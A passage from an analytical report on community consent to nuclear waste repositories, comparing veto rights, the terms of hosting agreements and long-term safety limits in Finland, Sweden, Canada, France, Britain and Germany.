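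A second vote after the safety review would deal with that. Östhammar's council considered something similar in October 2020, when Bertil Alm of the Centre Party and members of two other parties proposed making the town's approval conditional on a new council vote if the project ever came up for reconsideration, for example because of a new disposal method or foreign fuel. The council rejected this by 37 votes to 9 (Östhammar Municipality, *Sammanträdesprotokoll*, 2020). It also rejected another member's proposal to let the approval expire after 24 months. Yet in its statement of reasons, the council said it expected any reconsideration to need its approval, and it suggested that the government write this into the permit, which would give much the same protection as Alm's proposal but as a request rather than a condition.

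Repeat votes can also work against a community. Suppose each vote in an evenly divided town is like a coin toss. An implementer that may ask up to three times, stopping at the first yes, has an 87.5% chance of success (1 − 0.5³). If the town must vote yes twice in a row, the chance is 25%. Real votes are not independent, since most people keep their opinions. Still, the rule for asking again after a no matters as much as the rule for a single vote.

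### How large a majority

Alm and the other dissenters objected that the council was unconditionally giving up its veto on a matter that could have consequences for the next 100,000 years. Many clubs and companies require a two-thirds majority to change their own rules, even though they can reverse those changes later, so it seems strange to accept a repository on a majority of 78 votes.

One reason for a higher threshold is fairness to the minority. Another is stability, since support of 51% could fall to 49% a month later and the project needs local cooperation for more than a century. Östhammar and Ignace would both have met a two-thirds threshold, which suggests that siting can still be possible under such a rule.

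The argument against a two-thirds rule is that it lets just over a third of voters keep the spent fuel in surface stores, often beside other towns. A yes vote doesn't by itself put any fuel underground, because the regulator still has to approve the site. A simple majority therefore seems enough for an early vote on whether to continue with studies. A larger majority, or two simple majorities some years apart, would be easier to defend for the last vote at which the community can stop the project.

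### The British test of public support

Britain has put off most of these choices. Under the policy for England, and a similar one for Wales, the people of the potential host community must show that they are willing, in what the policy calls a test of public support, before the developer can seek permission to build. If they say no, the repository cannot go there. No community has reached this stage.

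The local partnership can choose a referendum, a formal consultation or a poll of a representative sample. The policy does not specify the question, the required majority or a minimum turnout.

A consultation, a poll and a full vote could easily give different answers. A consultation collects reasons and objections, but it cannot measure what share of the community agrees because people choose whether to respond. A poll can estimate that share, but only roughly. If South Bruce's electors had been split exactly as its voters were, a random poll of 1,000 electors would have shown a majority for no about one time in five. A good poll would be adequate for a community with 80% support, but in a divided one only a full vote would give the losing side much reason to accept the result.

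When the partnership chooses how to measure public support, it will probably know from earlier polls roughly how opinion stands, and its members include the developer, Nuclear Waste Services. This will cause suspicion, which partnerships could avoid by settling the form of the test, the question and the required majority now, while nobody knows which side the rules would help.

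## The right to refuse, and when it ends

However a community measures its willingness, its refusal protects it only if the implementer or the government has to comply. Finnish and Swedish law makes a host municipality's refusal binding. Canada has no such law, so Ignace and South Bruce depended on the NWMO's policy and then on the contracts they signed. In all three countries, the host loses the power to stop the project long before any waste arrives, but how much it knows about safety by then varies widely.

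### Vetoes in law

Finland has the simpler rule. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, nobody may build a major nuclear facility until the government has made a decision in principle that the project is good for society as a whole. The government must first establish that the host municipality is in favour, and if the council says no, it must reject the application, however important the project is to the country. Parliament then votes to uphold or cancel the government's decision, but cannot amend it. It upheld the decision on Olkiluoto in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

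Eurajoki consented to a limited amount of fuel. When the industry later wanted room for fuel from more reactors, Posiva needed new decisions in principle, and Eurajoki's council had to agree each time. A Finnish host can therefore refuse to let a project grow, although it cannot take back its consent to the project it accepted.

In Sweden, chapter 17 of the Environmental Code allows the government to approve a repository only if the municipal council has approved it, unless the project is exceptionally important to the nation. Even then, the government may not override a refusal if another site would be more suitable, or if a suitable site exists in another municipality that would probably accept the repository. The exception covers the storage and disposal of nuclear waste but not reactors, so a municipality has a stronger right to refuse a reactor than a waste facility.

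The strength of a Swedish veto depends on what other municipalities do. While Oskarshamn was still willing, the government would have struggled to override Östhammar, because SKB thought a safe repository was possible at Laxemar, in Oskarshamn. If Oskarshamn had dropped out, Östhammar's refusal would have been much easier to override. The government's power to override a veto most threatens the last willing municipality, which is also under the most pressure to agree. No government has used this power to impose a nuclear waste facility, and SKB left every municipality that turned it down.

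Both countries have been revising these laws. Finland has been preparing a replacement for the 1987 act, and Sweden may have municipalities decide earlier in the process. The changes are meant for future facilities and would not give Eurajoki or Östhammar another chance to refuse.

### The NWMO's promise

Canada's Nuclear Fuel Waste Act of 2002, which led to the NWMO's creation, gives no municipality a veto, but the NWMO offered one as a matter of policy. While its siting plan was still a draft, the NWMO's Kenneth Nash told a parliamentary committee that a community "has the right to withdraw", according to openparliament.ca.

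Under the NWMO's final plan, from 2010, communities could leave "up to and until the final agreement is signed", subject to the project meeting all regulatory requirements and receiving approval. This could mean either that a town could leave until the regulator approved the project, or that it could leave only until it signed, with regulatory approval as a separate condition for building.

The order of the NWMO's nine steps suggests that the right to refuse ends with the hosting agreement, because that agreement is step 6 and the regulatory review is step 7. Under Natural Resources Canada's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the NWMO, the NWMO would likewise start seeking approvals once it had a suitable site and a willing community. But a resident who read the principle in 2010 could reasonably have expected the right to last until the regulator had ruled.

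### When each host lost the power to stop

| | Eurajoki | Östhammar | Ignace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement begins | TVO starts drilling, 1987 | SKB asks to investigate, 1995 | Town asks to learn more, 2010 |
| Council agrees | January 2000 | October 2020 | July 2024 |
| Last chance to stop the project | December 2000, when the government decided | January 2022, when the government decided | July 2024, when the town declared itself willing |
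| What was known about safety | Borehole results and STUK's preliminary appraisal | SSM's review of the licence application, and the court's doubts about copper | The NWMO's own studies, with no licence application yet |
| What came later | Construction licence in 2015, operating licence in 2026 | SSM still reviewing a further safety report in April 2026 | Federal decision expected in 2030 |

The councils of Eurajoki and Östhammar might each have tried to change their answer up to the date when the government acted on it, but neither did.

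Östhammar was by far the best informed of the three towns. Eurajoki gave up its veto about four years before Posiva began digging the tunnel it used to study the rock at repository depth. If the rock had proved unsuitable, the town would have had to rely on Posiva or STUK to stop the project. Ignace is now in a similar position.

### What Ignace signed

The Township of Ignace signed its hosting agreement with the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) on 18 March 2024, a month before its ballot. It could still refuse after signing. If it gave no answer by 30 September, the NWMO could treat it as having withdrawn from the siting process. Once the council told the NWMO that the township was willing, the township could no longer withdraw under the agreement, though the NWMO can still abandon the site.

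If Ignace declares itself willing, section 5.2.1 requires it to support the NWMO before regulators, writing letters and speaking at hearings when the NWMO reasonably asks. The town may not argue that a regulator should refuse an approval, or back anyone else who does, including its own residents and other municipalities. It must also ensure that contractors it hires for the project follow the same restrictions. This requirement seems to cover the consultants it would need for an independent review.

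Under section 4.2.3, the town may not publicly make disparaging, false or misleading remarks about the project or the NWMO, or any statement "indicating that the Municipality does not support the Project". The NWMO can also ask it to declare its support publicly. The ban on critical statements continues even if the NWMO abandons the site and ends the contract.

The ban also has no stated starting point. Read literally, it applied from March 2024, so the council could not have told residents before the April ballot that it opposed the project. An arbitrator would probably read it more narrowly, since the contract plainly allows the town to decide that it is unwilling. But the council had to work under that wording during the ballot.

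An important exception in section 5.2.3 of the contract lets the town make statements to authorities that it reasonably believes are true, including criticism of "aspects of the Project". If the town thinks the NWMO has underestimated the effect on local housing, or that part of the safety case is weak, it can tell the regulator. It is much less clear whether the town could also say that the regulator should therefore refuse a licence.

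The exception is also narrower than it looks, because it limits only section 5.2. Under section 5.1, the NWMO shows the town its draft applications, and the town has 45 days to comment. If the town misses that deadline, it may not raise concerns about those documents with the regulator. If the NWMO rejects a comment, the town may repeat it to the regulator but may not go to court over it. The drafts are confidential, so the council cannot publish them for residents to comment on.

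These terms bind the township but not its residents, who can still campaign against the repository. By its terms, the contract does not limit the discretion of present or future councils over municipal permits, but that discretion matters little for the repository itself, which will lie outside the township's boundary. If the township breaks the contract and does not remedy the breach, the NWMO can suspend its payments. An arbitrator would settle any dispute in private.

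The contract also makes Ignace's support much weaker evidence of local opinion. Regulators could learn something from the council's declaration in July 2024 because the council could have refused. They will learn very little from a letter of support in 2029, because the council will have promised to write it.

### South Bruce's terms

South Bruce's hosting agreement, signed six weeks after Ignace's, was less restrictive. The duty to support the project began only if the town said yes. The town would then have had to speak in favour of the repository and could not have opposed a licence, but the articles on community support and regulatory hearings do not ban disparaging remarks. The town could also have repeated its rejected comments to regulators and asked for action on them, and it made no promise to stay out of court.

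The two contracts also differ on expansion. Ignace agreed in advance to support the burial of fuel from future reactors, as long as the NWMO gives it notice and a chance to comment. South Bruce promised to support only the original project and any changes it had accepted. The NWMO could still have expanded the repository without South Bruce's support, so neither town had the power over expansion that Eurajoki has.

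South Bruce could refuse and leave with an exit payment. If the NWMO had chosen South Bruce, the town could not have ended the contract, but the NWMO could have ended it at any time until the first waste went underground. The town could have revoked its willingness only after that point, when the NWMO no longer needed its consent.

### The case for certainty

The NWMO has good reasons to want a binding answer. Ignace's contract allows seven years for licensing, from 2025 to 2031, and Ontario elects its councils every four years. If each new council could withdraw, the NWMO might spend years on boreholes and hearings and then lose the site over an unrelated local dispute. A town that could leave at any time could also keep demanding more in exchange for staying. Other communities also need to know whether the search might return to them.

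This is a strong argument for ending the right to withdraw at some point, and for requiring the host not to obstruct the work afterwards. It is a much weaker argument for stopping the host from saying that it has changed its mind. Such a statement from Ignace would embarrass the NWMO, but would not by itself cancel a licence or block a road. The clause mainly keeps regulators and the public from learning something they would want to know.

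The NWMO could have had most of the certainty it wanted and still given Ignace a later chance to withdraw. For example, the contract could have let the town withdraw once, within six months of the regulator publishing its findings on the first licence application. The NWMO would have had to keep a second site available or accept the risk of starting again, which would have been expensive. But both contracts gave the NWMO up to four years after a town's yes to choose a site, and gave the towns no comparable period to reconsider.

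### The national-interest proposal

Since Ignace can no longer refuse, it matters more that somebody else still can. The federal government may be about to weaken that safeguard.

Murray (2026) reports in *Arctic roads, nuclear repository first to be designated as national interest projects* that the repository and two Arctic road projects are the first the government has proposed to list under the Building Canada Act. When the government lists a project, the act treats the findings needed for federal permits as already made in the project's favour. A minister then issues a document setting the conditions. The government's news release, reproduced in nuclear-news' *Canada Initiates Process to List Major [Nuclear] Projects* (2026), said listing would "provide confidence" that the project would get its key federal permits.

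Prokopchuk (2026), in *Canadian nuclear site question would become ‘how’ not ‘whether’ under new law*, contrasts the proposal with public meetings at which an Impact Assessment Agency official told residents the project was "not a done deal". Rinne reported that the nuclear regulator would keep its power over licences. The regulator could therefore still refuse a licence, but the separate federal judgement on whether the project's wider effects are acceptable would largely disappear.

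Opponents doubt that the regulator is enough. In We the Nuclear Free North's *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026), Northwatch's Brennain Lloyd says that listing would probably end the full impact assessment and that the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission has never refused a licence to a nuclear project. A regulator can have such a record without being lax, because it can send an application back until the applicant fixes it, much as STUK did with Posiva. But the record gives a sceptical resident little evidence that the commission would refuse a licence if it had to.

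We the Nuclear Free North also points out that the government made the two Arctic projects conditional on completing treaty-based assessments, but gave no such assurance for the repository. Part of the reason is probably legal, because modern treaties in the North set up their own assessment boards and Treaty 3 of 1873 did not. But Wabigoon Lake is carrying out its own review, and the government could have promised to wait for it. The coalition adds that the Treaty 3 chiefs voted unanimously against the repository in October 2024.

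Lloyd also told Law that the official notice describes a 160-year project, and she fears that nobody would assess safety after that. Her fear is probably overstated, because the commission would still need a safety case covering the period after closure. In a statement carried by nuclear-news, Nuclear Waste Watch has also attacked a separate proposal, Bill C-39, which it says would end independent impact assessments for nuclear projects.

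Nuclear-news reports that Dryden's council has opposed the listing. Ignace would find it hard to do the same, because its contract forbids it from doing anything that could delay the project without lawful justification, and objecting to a faster approval might well count. Ignace's agreement to take the waste therefore leaves it less free to defend the federal review than neighbouring Dryden, which was never asked.

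The government had hoped to decide by the autumn, but it is still taking comments and had not listed the project as of early December.

A listing would not cancel anyone's consent, and the hosts might welcome a faster start. But they agreed when the federal government could still reject the project after a full assessment. If that changes, the government should at least ask for their consent again, and the NWMO should release Ignace from its promise of support while Ignace decides.

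### Whether a veto makes agreement more likely

Supporters of consent-based siting often claim that a community is more likely to agree if it can refuse. There is a simple argument for this. Suppose a town thinks a repository has a 70% chance of benefiting it by 10 units and a 30% chance of harming it by 40. The implementer pays for the studies that will show which is true. If joining the search commits the town to hosting the repository, joining is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the town should stay out. If it can leave after seeing the studies, it avoids the loss, and joining is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

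This works only if the town can still withdraw when the evidence arrives. If its right to withdraw ends earlier, the town has to rely on the regulator to stop a bad project. If r is the chance that the regulator would do so, agreeing is worth 7 − 12(1 − r), which is positive when r is above about 42%. A town can therefore reasonably give up its veto early if it trusts the regulator enough. Weakening the later review may speed up the project, but it makes agreeing early harder to justify.

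The evidence mostly supports the claim that municipalities are more willing to join a search if they can later leave it. Oskarshamn agreed to a study only after demanding that everyone respect a later decision to leave. The contrast between SKB's early drilling, which drew protests, and its later drilling in Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which had agreed to it, also supports the claim, but less clearly, because both municipalities already had nuclear plants.

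Even with a veto, four of SKB's eight candidate towns in Sweden refused. SKB still found a site because it had started with enough candidates. In a search with only one or two suitable places, the same rate of refusal could easily end the programme.

Other factors besides a veto affect whether siting succeeds. In *Siting Noxious Facilities* (1993), Howard Kunreuther, Kevin Fitzgerald and Thomas Aarts compared 29 attempts to site waste facilities in North America. Success was most likely where the community thought the design was appropriate and the facility met local needs. Finland and Sweden also had respected regulators and host communities that already depended on the nuclear industry, so nobody can tell how much of their success came from the veto. France has kept its project at Bure going for decades without a veto.

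The NWMO will soon have another chance to set the terms in its search for a second repository. Before any community applies, the NWMO should state whose "final decision" will end the right to withdraw and whether the regulator will report before that decision.

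## Consent to a risk that outlasts the people who give it

A community that accepts a repository also decides for future generations, who cannot consent, even if it could refuse until the last moment. A period of 100,000 years spans about 4,000 generations, and most of the people who live near Olkiluoto or Revell in that time may have no connection with today's residents. No state, company or church has lasted for even 10,000 years. In *Burying Uncertainty*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1993) notes that the Egyptians could not protect the tombs of the pharaohs for 4,000 years, and that looters reached some within centuries.

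### A limit in place of a vote

Regulators cannot ask future generations what risk they would accept. Instead, regulators limit the harm a repository may do to the people most exposed to it, and the implementer must show that the repository's design meets that limit.

Finland's Nuclear Energy Decree requires that, after a repository closes, the most exposed people receive less than 0.1 millisieverts a year. (Millisieverts measure radiation dose by its likely effect on health.) The average dose to everyone else must be negligible. These limits apply for as long as doses can be estimated reliably, which must be at least several thousand years. For later periods, STUK, the nuclear regulator, caps the amount of each radioactive substance that may escape, so that the effects are no greater than those of natural radioactivity in the ground.

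The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Regulations and General Advice Concerning the Protection of Human Health* (2009) limit the annual risk of cancer, fatal or not, and hereditary disease to one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. SKB calculates this risk by multiplying the chance that someone receives a dose by the chance that the dose harms them, which the regulations put at 7.3% per sievert.

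Suppose a damaged canister contaminates a well, and the family that drinks from it receives 0.1 millisieverts a year. Their annual risk is 0.0001 × 0.073 = 0.0000073, or about one in 137,000. Natural radiation, including radon gas in homes, gives people an average of about 2.4 millisieverts a year worldwide, which by the same method is a risk of about one in 5,700. The well would therefore add roughly 4% to the family's dose from natural radiation.

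| | Dose, millisieverts a year | Annual risk, per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish limit | 0.014 | 1 |
| Finnish limit | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| SSM's test case, in which every canister fails early | About 1 | 73 |
| Natural radiation, world average | 2.4 | 175 |

These risks assume that harm falls in proportion to dose, which nobody can check directly at such low levels.

If only a few people are exposed, such as the users of one drilled well, the Swedish authority accepts a risk of up to ten in a million. The gap between Sweden's limit and Finland's looser one is therefore smaller than the apparent factor of seven, and the family in the example would be within both limits.

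Finnish law protects later generations less strictly in one respect. While the repository is operating normally, its neighbours may receive only 0.01 millisieverts a year, a tenth of the limit after closure. The two limits are not quite comparable, because the later one must also allow for barriers that have partly degraded. The later limit is also the same as Finland's limit for people living beside a working reactor, as Eurajoki's residents do now. Still, a resident could fairly ask why the limit is higher for people who never agreed to the repository.

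### How far the calculations reach

Under the Swedish advice, a risk analysis can be highly credible for about the first 1,000 years. SKB must still calculate risks for about 100,000 years, long enough to include an ice age, and may have to continue for up to a million. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority says a strict comparison with the risk limit is no longer meaningful beyond 100,000 years. If the calculated risk exceeds the limit, SKB must explain why and say what could improve the design.

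The one-in-a-million limit therefore stops being a pass-or-fail test before the first canister at Forsmark would be expected to fail, according to SKB's own analysis. This reflects the limits of what anyone can calculate, but it also means that the strictest protection covers the period when the copper should be intact anyway.

Regulators deal with uncertainty mainly by requiring caution. STUK's *Regulation on the Safety of Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018) requires Posiva to overstate releases and doses in its calculations, so that the real ones will almost certainly be lower. In Sweden, SKB must meet the risk limit separately for each of several possible future climates. Where the calculated risk is very uncertain, SSM gives more weight to whether SKB has used the best barriers it reasonably can. SKB must also work out what would happen if someone drilled into the repository by accident,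 though it need not count the harm to the drillers.

Averaging can hide who bears the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an earthquake damages the repository and exposes people nearby to 1 millisievert a year for some time. Averaged over all possible futures, their annual risk is 0.73 in a million, which is within the limit. If the earthquake happens, the annual risk to people living just after it is 73 in a million. SSM advises applicants to report the second figure as well in such cases.

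### Keeping the choice open

A limit protects future people without giving them a say. Several programmes try to give at least the next few generations some choice by proceeding in stages and keeping the waste retrievable.

Canada's federal government adopted its version, adaptive phased management, in 2007. Under the NWMO's 2010 siting plan, staff will monitor the fuel throughout and be able to retrieve it at any time before closure. Workers will seal the tunnels and shafts only when the community, the NWMO and the regulators agree. Later residents of Ignace could therefore refuse to let the repository be sealed, even though the town can no longer prevent it from opening.

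Finland relies more on repeated review. Posiva must give STUK a safety assessment within ten years. Even if disposal starts in 2027 at the full rate, at most about a sixth of the licensed fuel will be underground by then, so an unfavourable finding could still affect what happens to the rest. Posiva must also monitor the repository during operation and update the safety case again before closure. World Nuclear News reports that Posiva must also preserve the essential records for the state to use after closure.

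France has gone furthest in requiring by law that later generations have a choice. Andra wants to build its Cigéo repository about 500 metres down in clay at Bure and start placing waste there in 2050. A 2016 law requires the project to be reversible. The definition of reversibility, which the Conseil constitutionnel (2023) quotes, is the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository or to reconsider earlier choices. Reversibility has four parts: gradual development, adaptability, flexibility and retrievability, which is the ability to get the waste back out.

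Reversibility must last at least 100 years, and only a new law can authorise final closure, according to the text in the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 11 juillet 2016* (2016). Parliament must also pass a law before Andra can go beyond a pilot phase. The Senate cut the longest interval between reviews of reversibility from ten years to five, according to an Assemblée nationale report on the bill.

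Opponents challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel in 2023, arguing that it fails later generations because the guarantee expires. The court held that Parliament must preserve later generations' freedom of choice when it passes measures that could do serious and lasting environmental harm, but found that the law's safeguards were enough.

The 2026 public inquiry into Cigéo drew 3,166 contributions and ended in a favourable opinion with two reservations (nuclear-news, *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations*, 2026). One called for stronger parliamentary oversight of the pilot phase, including its limits in time and space. The other concerned the reviews of reversibility. A working group of Anccli (2025), the national association of local information committees, had already proposed that those reviews cover the current state of each of the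 four parts and any gap between what Andra forecast and what happened. Without such a comparison, a review could easily just restate the plan.

The inquiry's commissioners thought Andra could fill the remaining gaps in its case during the pilot phase. The French regulator also wants more evidence before the repository opens, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves safety case for French repository*. This is a reasonable use of a pilot, provided that Parliament could really reject the repository afterwards. By then France will have spent much of the project's estimated €33 billion, or at least the €9.7 billion expected for the first phase of construction.

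### Easy retrieval and safe closure

Shrader-Frechette writes that nobody can both monitor waste easily and isolate it completely. An open repository needs pumps, ventilation, guards and money. Its tunnels let in air and water and give anyone who wants the plutonium a way in. If a war or an economic collapse drove the staff away, an open repository would be much more dangerous than a sealed one.

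Sealing makes retrieval harder but not impossible. SKB has freed a full-size test canister from swollen clay at its underground laboratory, and a later society could dig new tunnels if it had the skill and a strong enough reason. In France, even the legal minimum is in doubt. A parliamentary inquiry into nuclear safety, excerpted in Bure en Retz's *Extrait rapport commission sûreté nucléaire*, concluded that reversibility seemed possible only in the first few decades of operation. An environmental federation told the inquiry that retrieving the packages was technically unthinkable. A submission from the Université de Pau et des Pays de l’Adour (2026) argues that the legal definition is too vague, and quotes an opponent who calls reversibility just a way to get decisions through.

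That criticism has some merit. A promise of retrieval can persuade a hesitant resident today, but nobody will test it for decades. Andra should have to demonstrate retrieval from a realistic tunnel during the pilot, at its own expense, before Parliament votes on whether to continue.

When the current generation's responsibility to contain the waste conflicts with the freedom of future generations, Sweden puts containment first. SKB must design the repository mainly to protect people, and must report how any measure that eases access would affect that protection. In the 1980s, KASAM suggested a good compromise, which was that a repository should make later supervision unnecessary but not impossible. The subtitle of KASAM's *Nuclear Waste, State-of-the-Art Report 2007* (2007) names both responsibility and freedom.

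### Whether anyone can consent for later people

The usual argument for burial is that the people who used the electricity should deal with the waste. The NWMO says that Canadians it consulted thought it "imprudent and unfair to future generations to wait any longer". Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, told Nuclear Engineering International that the company's job is to make sure the current generation takes responsibility for its own fuel. Both organisations exist to build repositories, so it is unsurprising that they favour this argument. It is still a good argument against leaving later generations to pay for the waste, but it does not show that burying the waste soon is the best way to protect them.

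In a book mainly about Yucca Mountain, Shrader-Frechette argues that permanent disposal denies later generations free and informed consent, and gives them the risk while earlier ones had the benefit. She also distrusts long-term predictions. At Maxey Flats, a low-level waste site in Kentucky, officials said that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. By her account, it was two miles away in less than ten years. She accepts that Maxey Flats differed from Yucca Mountain in its rock and its waste. Workers there also used no canisters, so the case is better evidence that officials can be overconfident than it is of how copper canisters would perform in granite.

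Her alternative is to store the waste for about a century in monitored facilities above ground, in communities that have negotiated terms, while scientists continue to test sites for burial. This would leave more of the burden with the people who made the waste, and scientists might find a better treatment in the meantime.

Later people have not consented to surface storage either, and neither have many of the people who live beside it now, as the objections from Saugeen and Oskarshamn to indefinite storage show. If the lack of later people's consent rules out burial, it also rules out every other option, including doing nothing. The options therefore have to be compared by which leaves later people with less danger and more choice.

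Burying spent fuel is less dangerous over long periods than storing it on the surface. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, told Euronews' *In Finland, the world's first facility to bury nuclear waste* (2026) that there is no good option, but that burial is better than leaving the fuel on the surface, where saboteurs could reach it. He also said the risks of burial will fall mainly on future generations. A surface store also needs guards and replacement containers for as long as the fuel is there. If the chance of this upkeep ending were 0.1% a year, the chance of it ending at some point would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

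Shrader-Frechette proposes only the century, so the longer figure is not a direct objection to her plan. But she cites official American warnings that nobody can rely on institutions to guard the waste for more than 100 years, and her plan would need a new decision at just that point. Hope for a better treatment has also weakened. The NWMO studied reprocessing and found it prohibitively expensive for Canadian fuel, and France, which leads research on reprocessing, still needs a repository.

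In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Finnish fuel spends 20 to 50 years in storage pools before burial. By the 2040s, Canada's oldest fuel will have been stored for more than 50 years, and it will then stay retrievable for more than a century. The rest of her objection applies mostly to closure, when later people lose their easiest way of changing the decision.

### What a local vote can settle

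Residents can legitimately decide about what will happen to them and their children, including the construction, the lorries, the jobs, the payments and the change in what their town is known for. They can also refuse the repository simply because they do not want it, even if it is safe. Their consent justifies building it there rather than in other places that might be equally safe.

A host community's consent cannot make a higher risk acceptable for someone drinking from a well in 50,000 years. Ignace's payments stop in 2105, so the people who receive the money are entirely different from those a failed canister would harm. A host that accepted a weaker safety standard for a larger payment would be selling other people's safety. The standard therefore has to come from national law and apply equally to every candidate site, no matter how willing the host is. A host may reasonably ask for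 more protection than the law requires, but it may not ask for less.

National regulators have no mandate from later generations either. The best they can do is refuse to impose on those generations a risk that people today would reject for themselves. The Swedish and Finnish limits come fairly close to that, for as far into the future as the calculations can be trusted.

If the NWMO keeps its 2010 promise about sealing the repository, people living in Ignace and Wabigoon Lake in the 2170s or later will still have a direct say on its closure. Payments to Ignace will have ended about 70 years earlier, so its residents could consider closure without being offered money.

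## Voluntary siting that collapsed: Britain, Germany and the United States

Britain has twice asked for volunteers to host a repository, the United States has asked several times, and a German committee designed a voluntary search that no government ever ran. None of the three countries has a site for its spent fuel. These failures help test explanations of why Finland, Sweden and Canada found hosts, because the failed programmes shared several features with the successful ones.

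### Two boroughs agree and their county refuses

In the 1990s Nirex, the British nuclear industry's waste company, picked a site near Sellafield, the complex in west Cumbria that stores most of the country's dangerous waste, and applied to build an underground laboratory there. The government refused permission in 1997, after a public inquiry inspector criticised the site's geology and the way Nirex had chosen it. In 2008 ministers instead invited communities, for the first time, to discuss hosting a repository without committing themselves. They said the host could expect a package of benefits but did not say how large it would be.

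Two boroughs, Copeland and Allerdale, came forward, and Cumbria County Council, the tier of local government above them, joined the talks. The three councils set up the West Cumbria MRWS Partnership, which held three rounds of public consultation. According to its *Final Report*, desk studies would come next, followed by site investigations, and the councils could withdraw until those investigations ended. Shepway, a district in Kent, asked its residents about volunteering in 2012 and then decided against it.

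The government had agreed in 2011 that the search would continue only if both the borough and the county voted for it. On 30 January 2013 Copeland's leaders voted 6 to 1 in favour and the county's cabinet voted 7 to 3 against, as the BBC's *Cumbria nuclear project rejected by councillors* reported. Allerdale also voted yes, but the search could not continue without the county's approval.

The county's leader, Eddie Martin, said the geology was too uncertain and the waste should go to "the safest place, not the easiest". The cabinet also worried about the legal basis of the right to withdraw and what a repository would do to the Lake District's reputation.

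Councillors already had the findings of the 1990s inquiry to support their geological objection, though it was odd in one way, since they were voting on whether to start studies that might have settled it. They were also right to want a stronger guarantee that they could withdraw, because the existing one was only government policy, much like the NWMO's promise in Canada.

*Cumbria nuclear store decision upheld on appeal* (Blake, 2013) reported that a survey had found 53% of Cumbrians in favour, so the cabinet may have overruled a small majority. The county's scrutiny panel still upheld the decision unanimously. World Nuclear News' *Cumbrian councils to explore radwaste options* reported that the leaders of the two boroughs sent a joint letter the next day and that Copeland's leader offered to "go it alone", but the 2011 agreement did not allow Copeland to do so.

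Most people in Cumbria lived nowhere near a possible site. They would have shared any damage to tourism and received few of the jobs. Dryden, Ontario, is in roughly the same position but lacks the veto that Cumbria's wider district had.

### Five areas, then two

A 2018 policy stopped counties from keeping willing boroughs out of the search. Anyone could open talks with the developer, now called Nuclear Waste Services (NWS), but at least one main local council had to join before a partnership could form. Each partnership area could get up to £1 million a year for local projects, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling began. Residents would make the final decision in a test of public support.

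Five areas entered the siting process. Three were in Cumbria (Allerdale, Mid Copeland and South Copeland) and two were on the east coast (around Theddlethorpe in Lincolnshire and in South Holderness in Yorkshire). Three areas have since been lost, two of them because of community pushback. NWS dropped the third, Allerdale, in 2023 because it had found too little suitable rock there. nuclear-news' *Special investigation* (2026), which reprints an Energy Voice story, wrongly attributes all three losses to community pushback.

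South Holderness withdrew the fastest. East Riding of Yorkshire Council joined a working group with NWS in early 2024 and voted to leave one month later, according to World Nuclear News' *Holderness withdraws from UK repository siting process*.

The siting process in Lincolnshire lasted nearly four years. Nuclear Waste Services (NWS) had discussed putting the surface buildings on a disused gas terminal by the sea, but in early 2025 it named farmland several miles inland instead. Control of the county council changed in the May elections, and the council withdrew in June. People living around the farmland had had much less reason to follow the talks while the terminal was the expected site, so the years of engagement had probably reached many of the wrong residents.

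In 2023 the government replaced Cumbria's county and borough councils with two single-tier authorities. One of them, Cumberland Council, covers both areas still in the search. County and borough can therefore no longer split there as they did in 2013, but Cumberland could end the national search with one vote.

The council is waiting for ministers. Cooper (2026), in *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?*, reports that NWS is looking at rock under the seabed and at land near Seascale and Haverigg. In May 2026 NWS recommended which area or areas should be investigated in detail, including by deep drilling. The government has not published the recommendation, and the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, had still not decided in late November. David Moore, a councillor whose ward includes Sellafield, said the government had promised a decision before the summer recess, and he fears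 that the community will "get frustrated and walk away". Cumberland's leader, Mark Fryer, also wants an answer soon.

Money may explain much of the delay. The repository would cost between £20 billion and £53 billion at 2017–18 prices, and the government's infrastructure authority has rated the project red. The nuclear regulator has linked slower progress to spending decisions. If this search collapses, it could be because the government lost interest before the community did.

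### Gorleben and a voluntary plan that nobody used

Germany's first choice was a salt dome at Gorleben, in a thinly populated corner of Lower Saxony bordered by East Germany on three sides. Ernst Albrecht, the state's premier, named it in February 1977 as the site for both a reprocessing plant and a repository. Tens of thousands of people marched on Hanover two years later. Albrecht gave up the reprocessing plant, but exploration of the salt continued, and from 1995 thousands of police had to guard the shipments of waste to a surface store nearby.

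In 1999 the environment minister, Jürgen Trittin of the Greens, asked a committee of experts to design a new search from scratch. The committee, AkEnd, reported in December 2002. Under its plan, geologists would start with the whole country, rule out unsuitable areas and identify the best of the rest. People in those regions would then say whether they were willing to take part, first before surface exploration and again before anyone dug shafts. They would have money for their own experts and help with a regional development plan. If too few regions agreed, the Bundestag, the federal parliament, would decide how to go on.

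AkEnd's process, like Finland's, put geology first and willingness second. The committee wanted the political parties, the industry and the public to agree on these rules before anyone applied them, and the plan failed at that step. The power companies had already paid for most of the work at Gorleben and did not want to pay for alternatives. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, also preferred to finish exploring Gorleben. Trittin's coalition lost power in 2005 without passing a law.

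Nobody ever asked a region whether it was willing to host a repository, so AkEnd is not evidence for or against voluntary siting in Germany, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that voluntary siting does not work there.

### A German search without a veto

The deadlock ended after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Germany decided to close all its reactors, and Baden-Württemberg, under a new Green premier, accepted a search that would include its own territory. Parliament passed a site selection law in 2013 and rewrote it in 2017.

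The law keeps AkEnd's principle of starting from a blank map but drops the local votes it proposed. BGE, a federally owned company, compares the rock and proposes areas. The regulator, BASE, reviews the proposals and organises public participation, and the Bundestag decides by statute at the end of each of three phases. Every proposed region will get a regional conference that can hire experts and require BGE to re-examine its proposal. Residents and municipalities can also go to court, but neither municipalities nor states can refuse a site.

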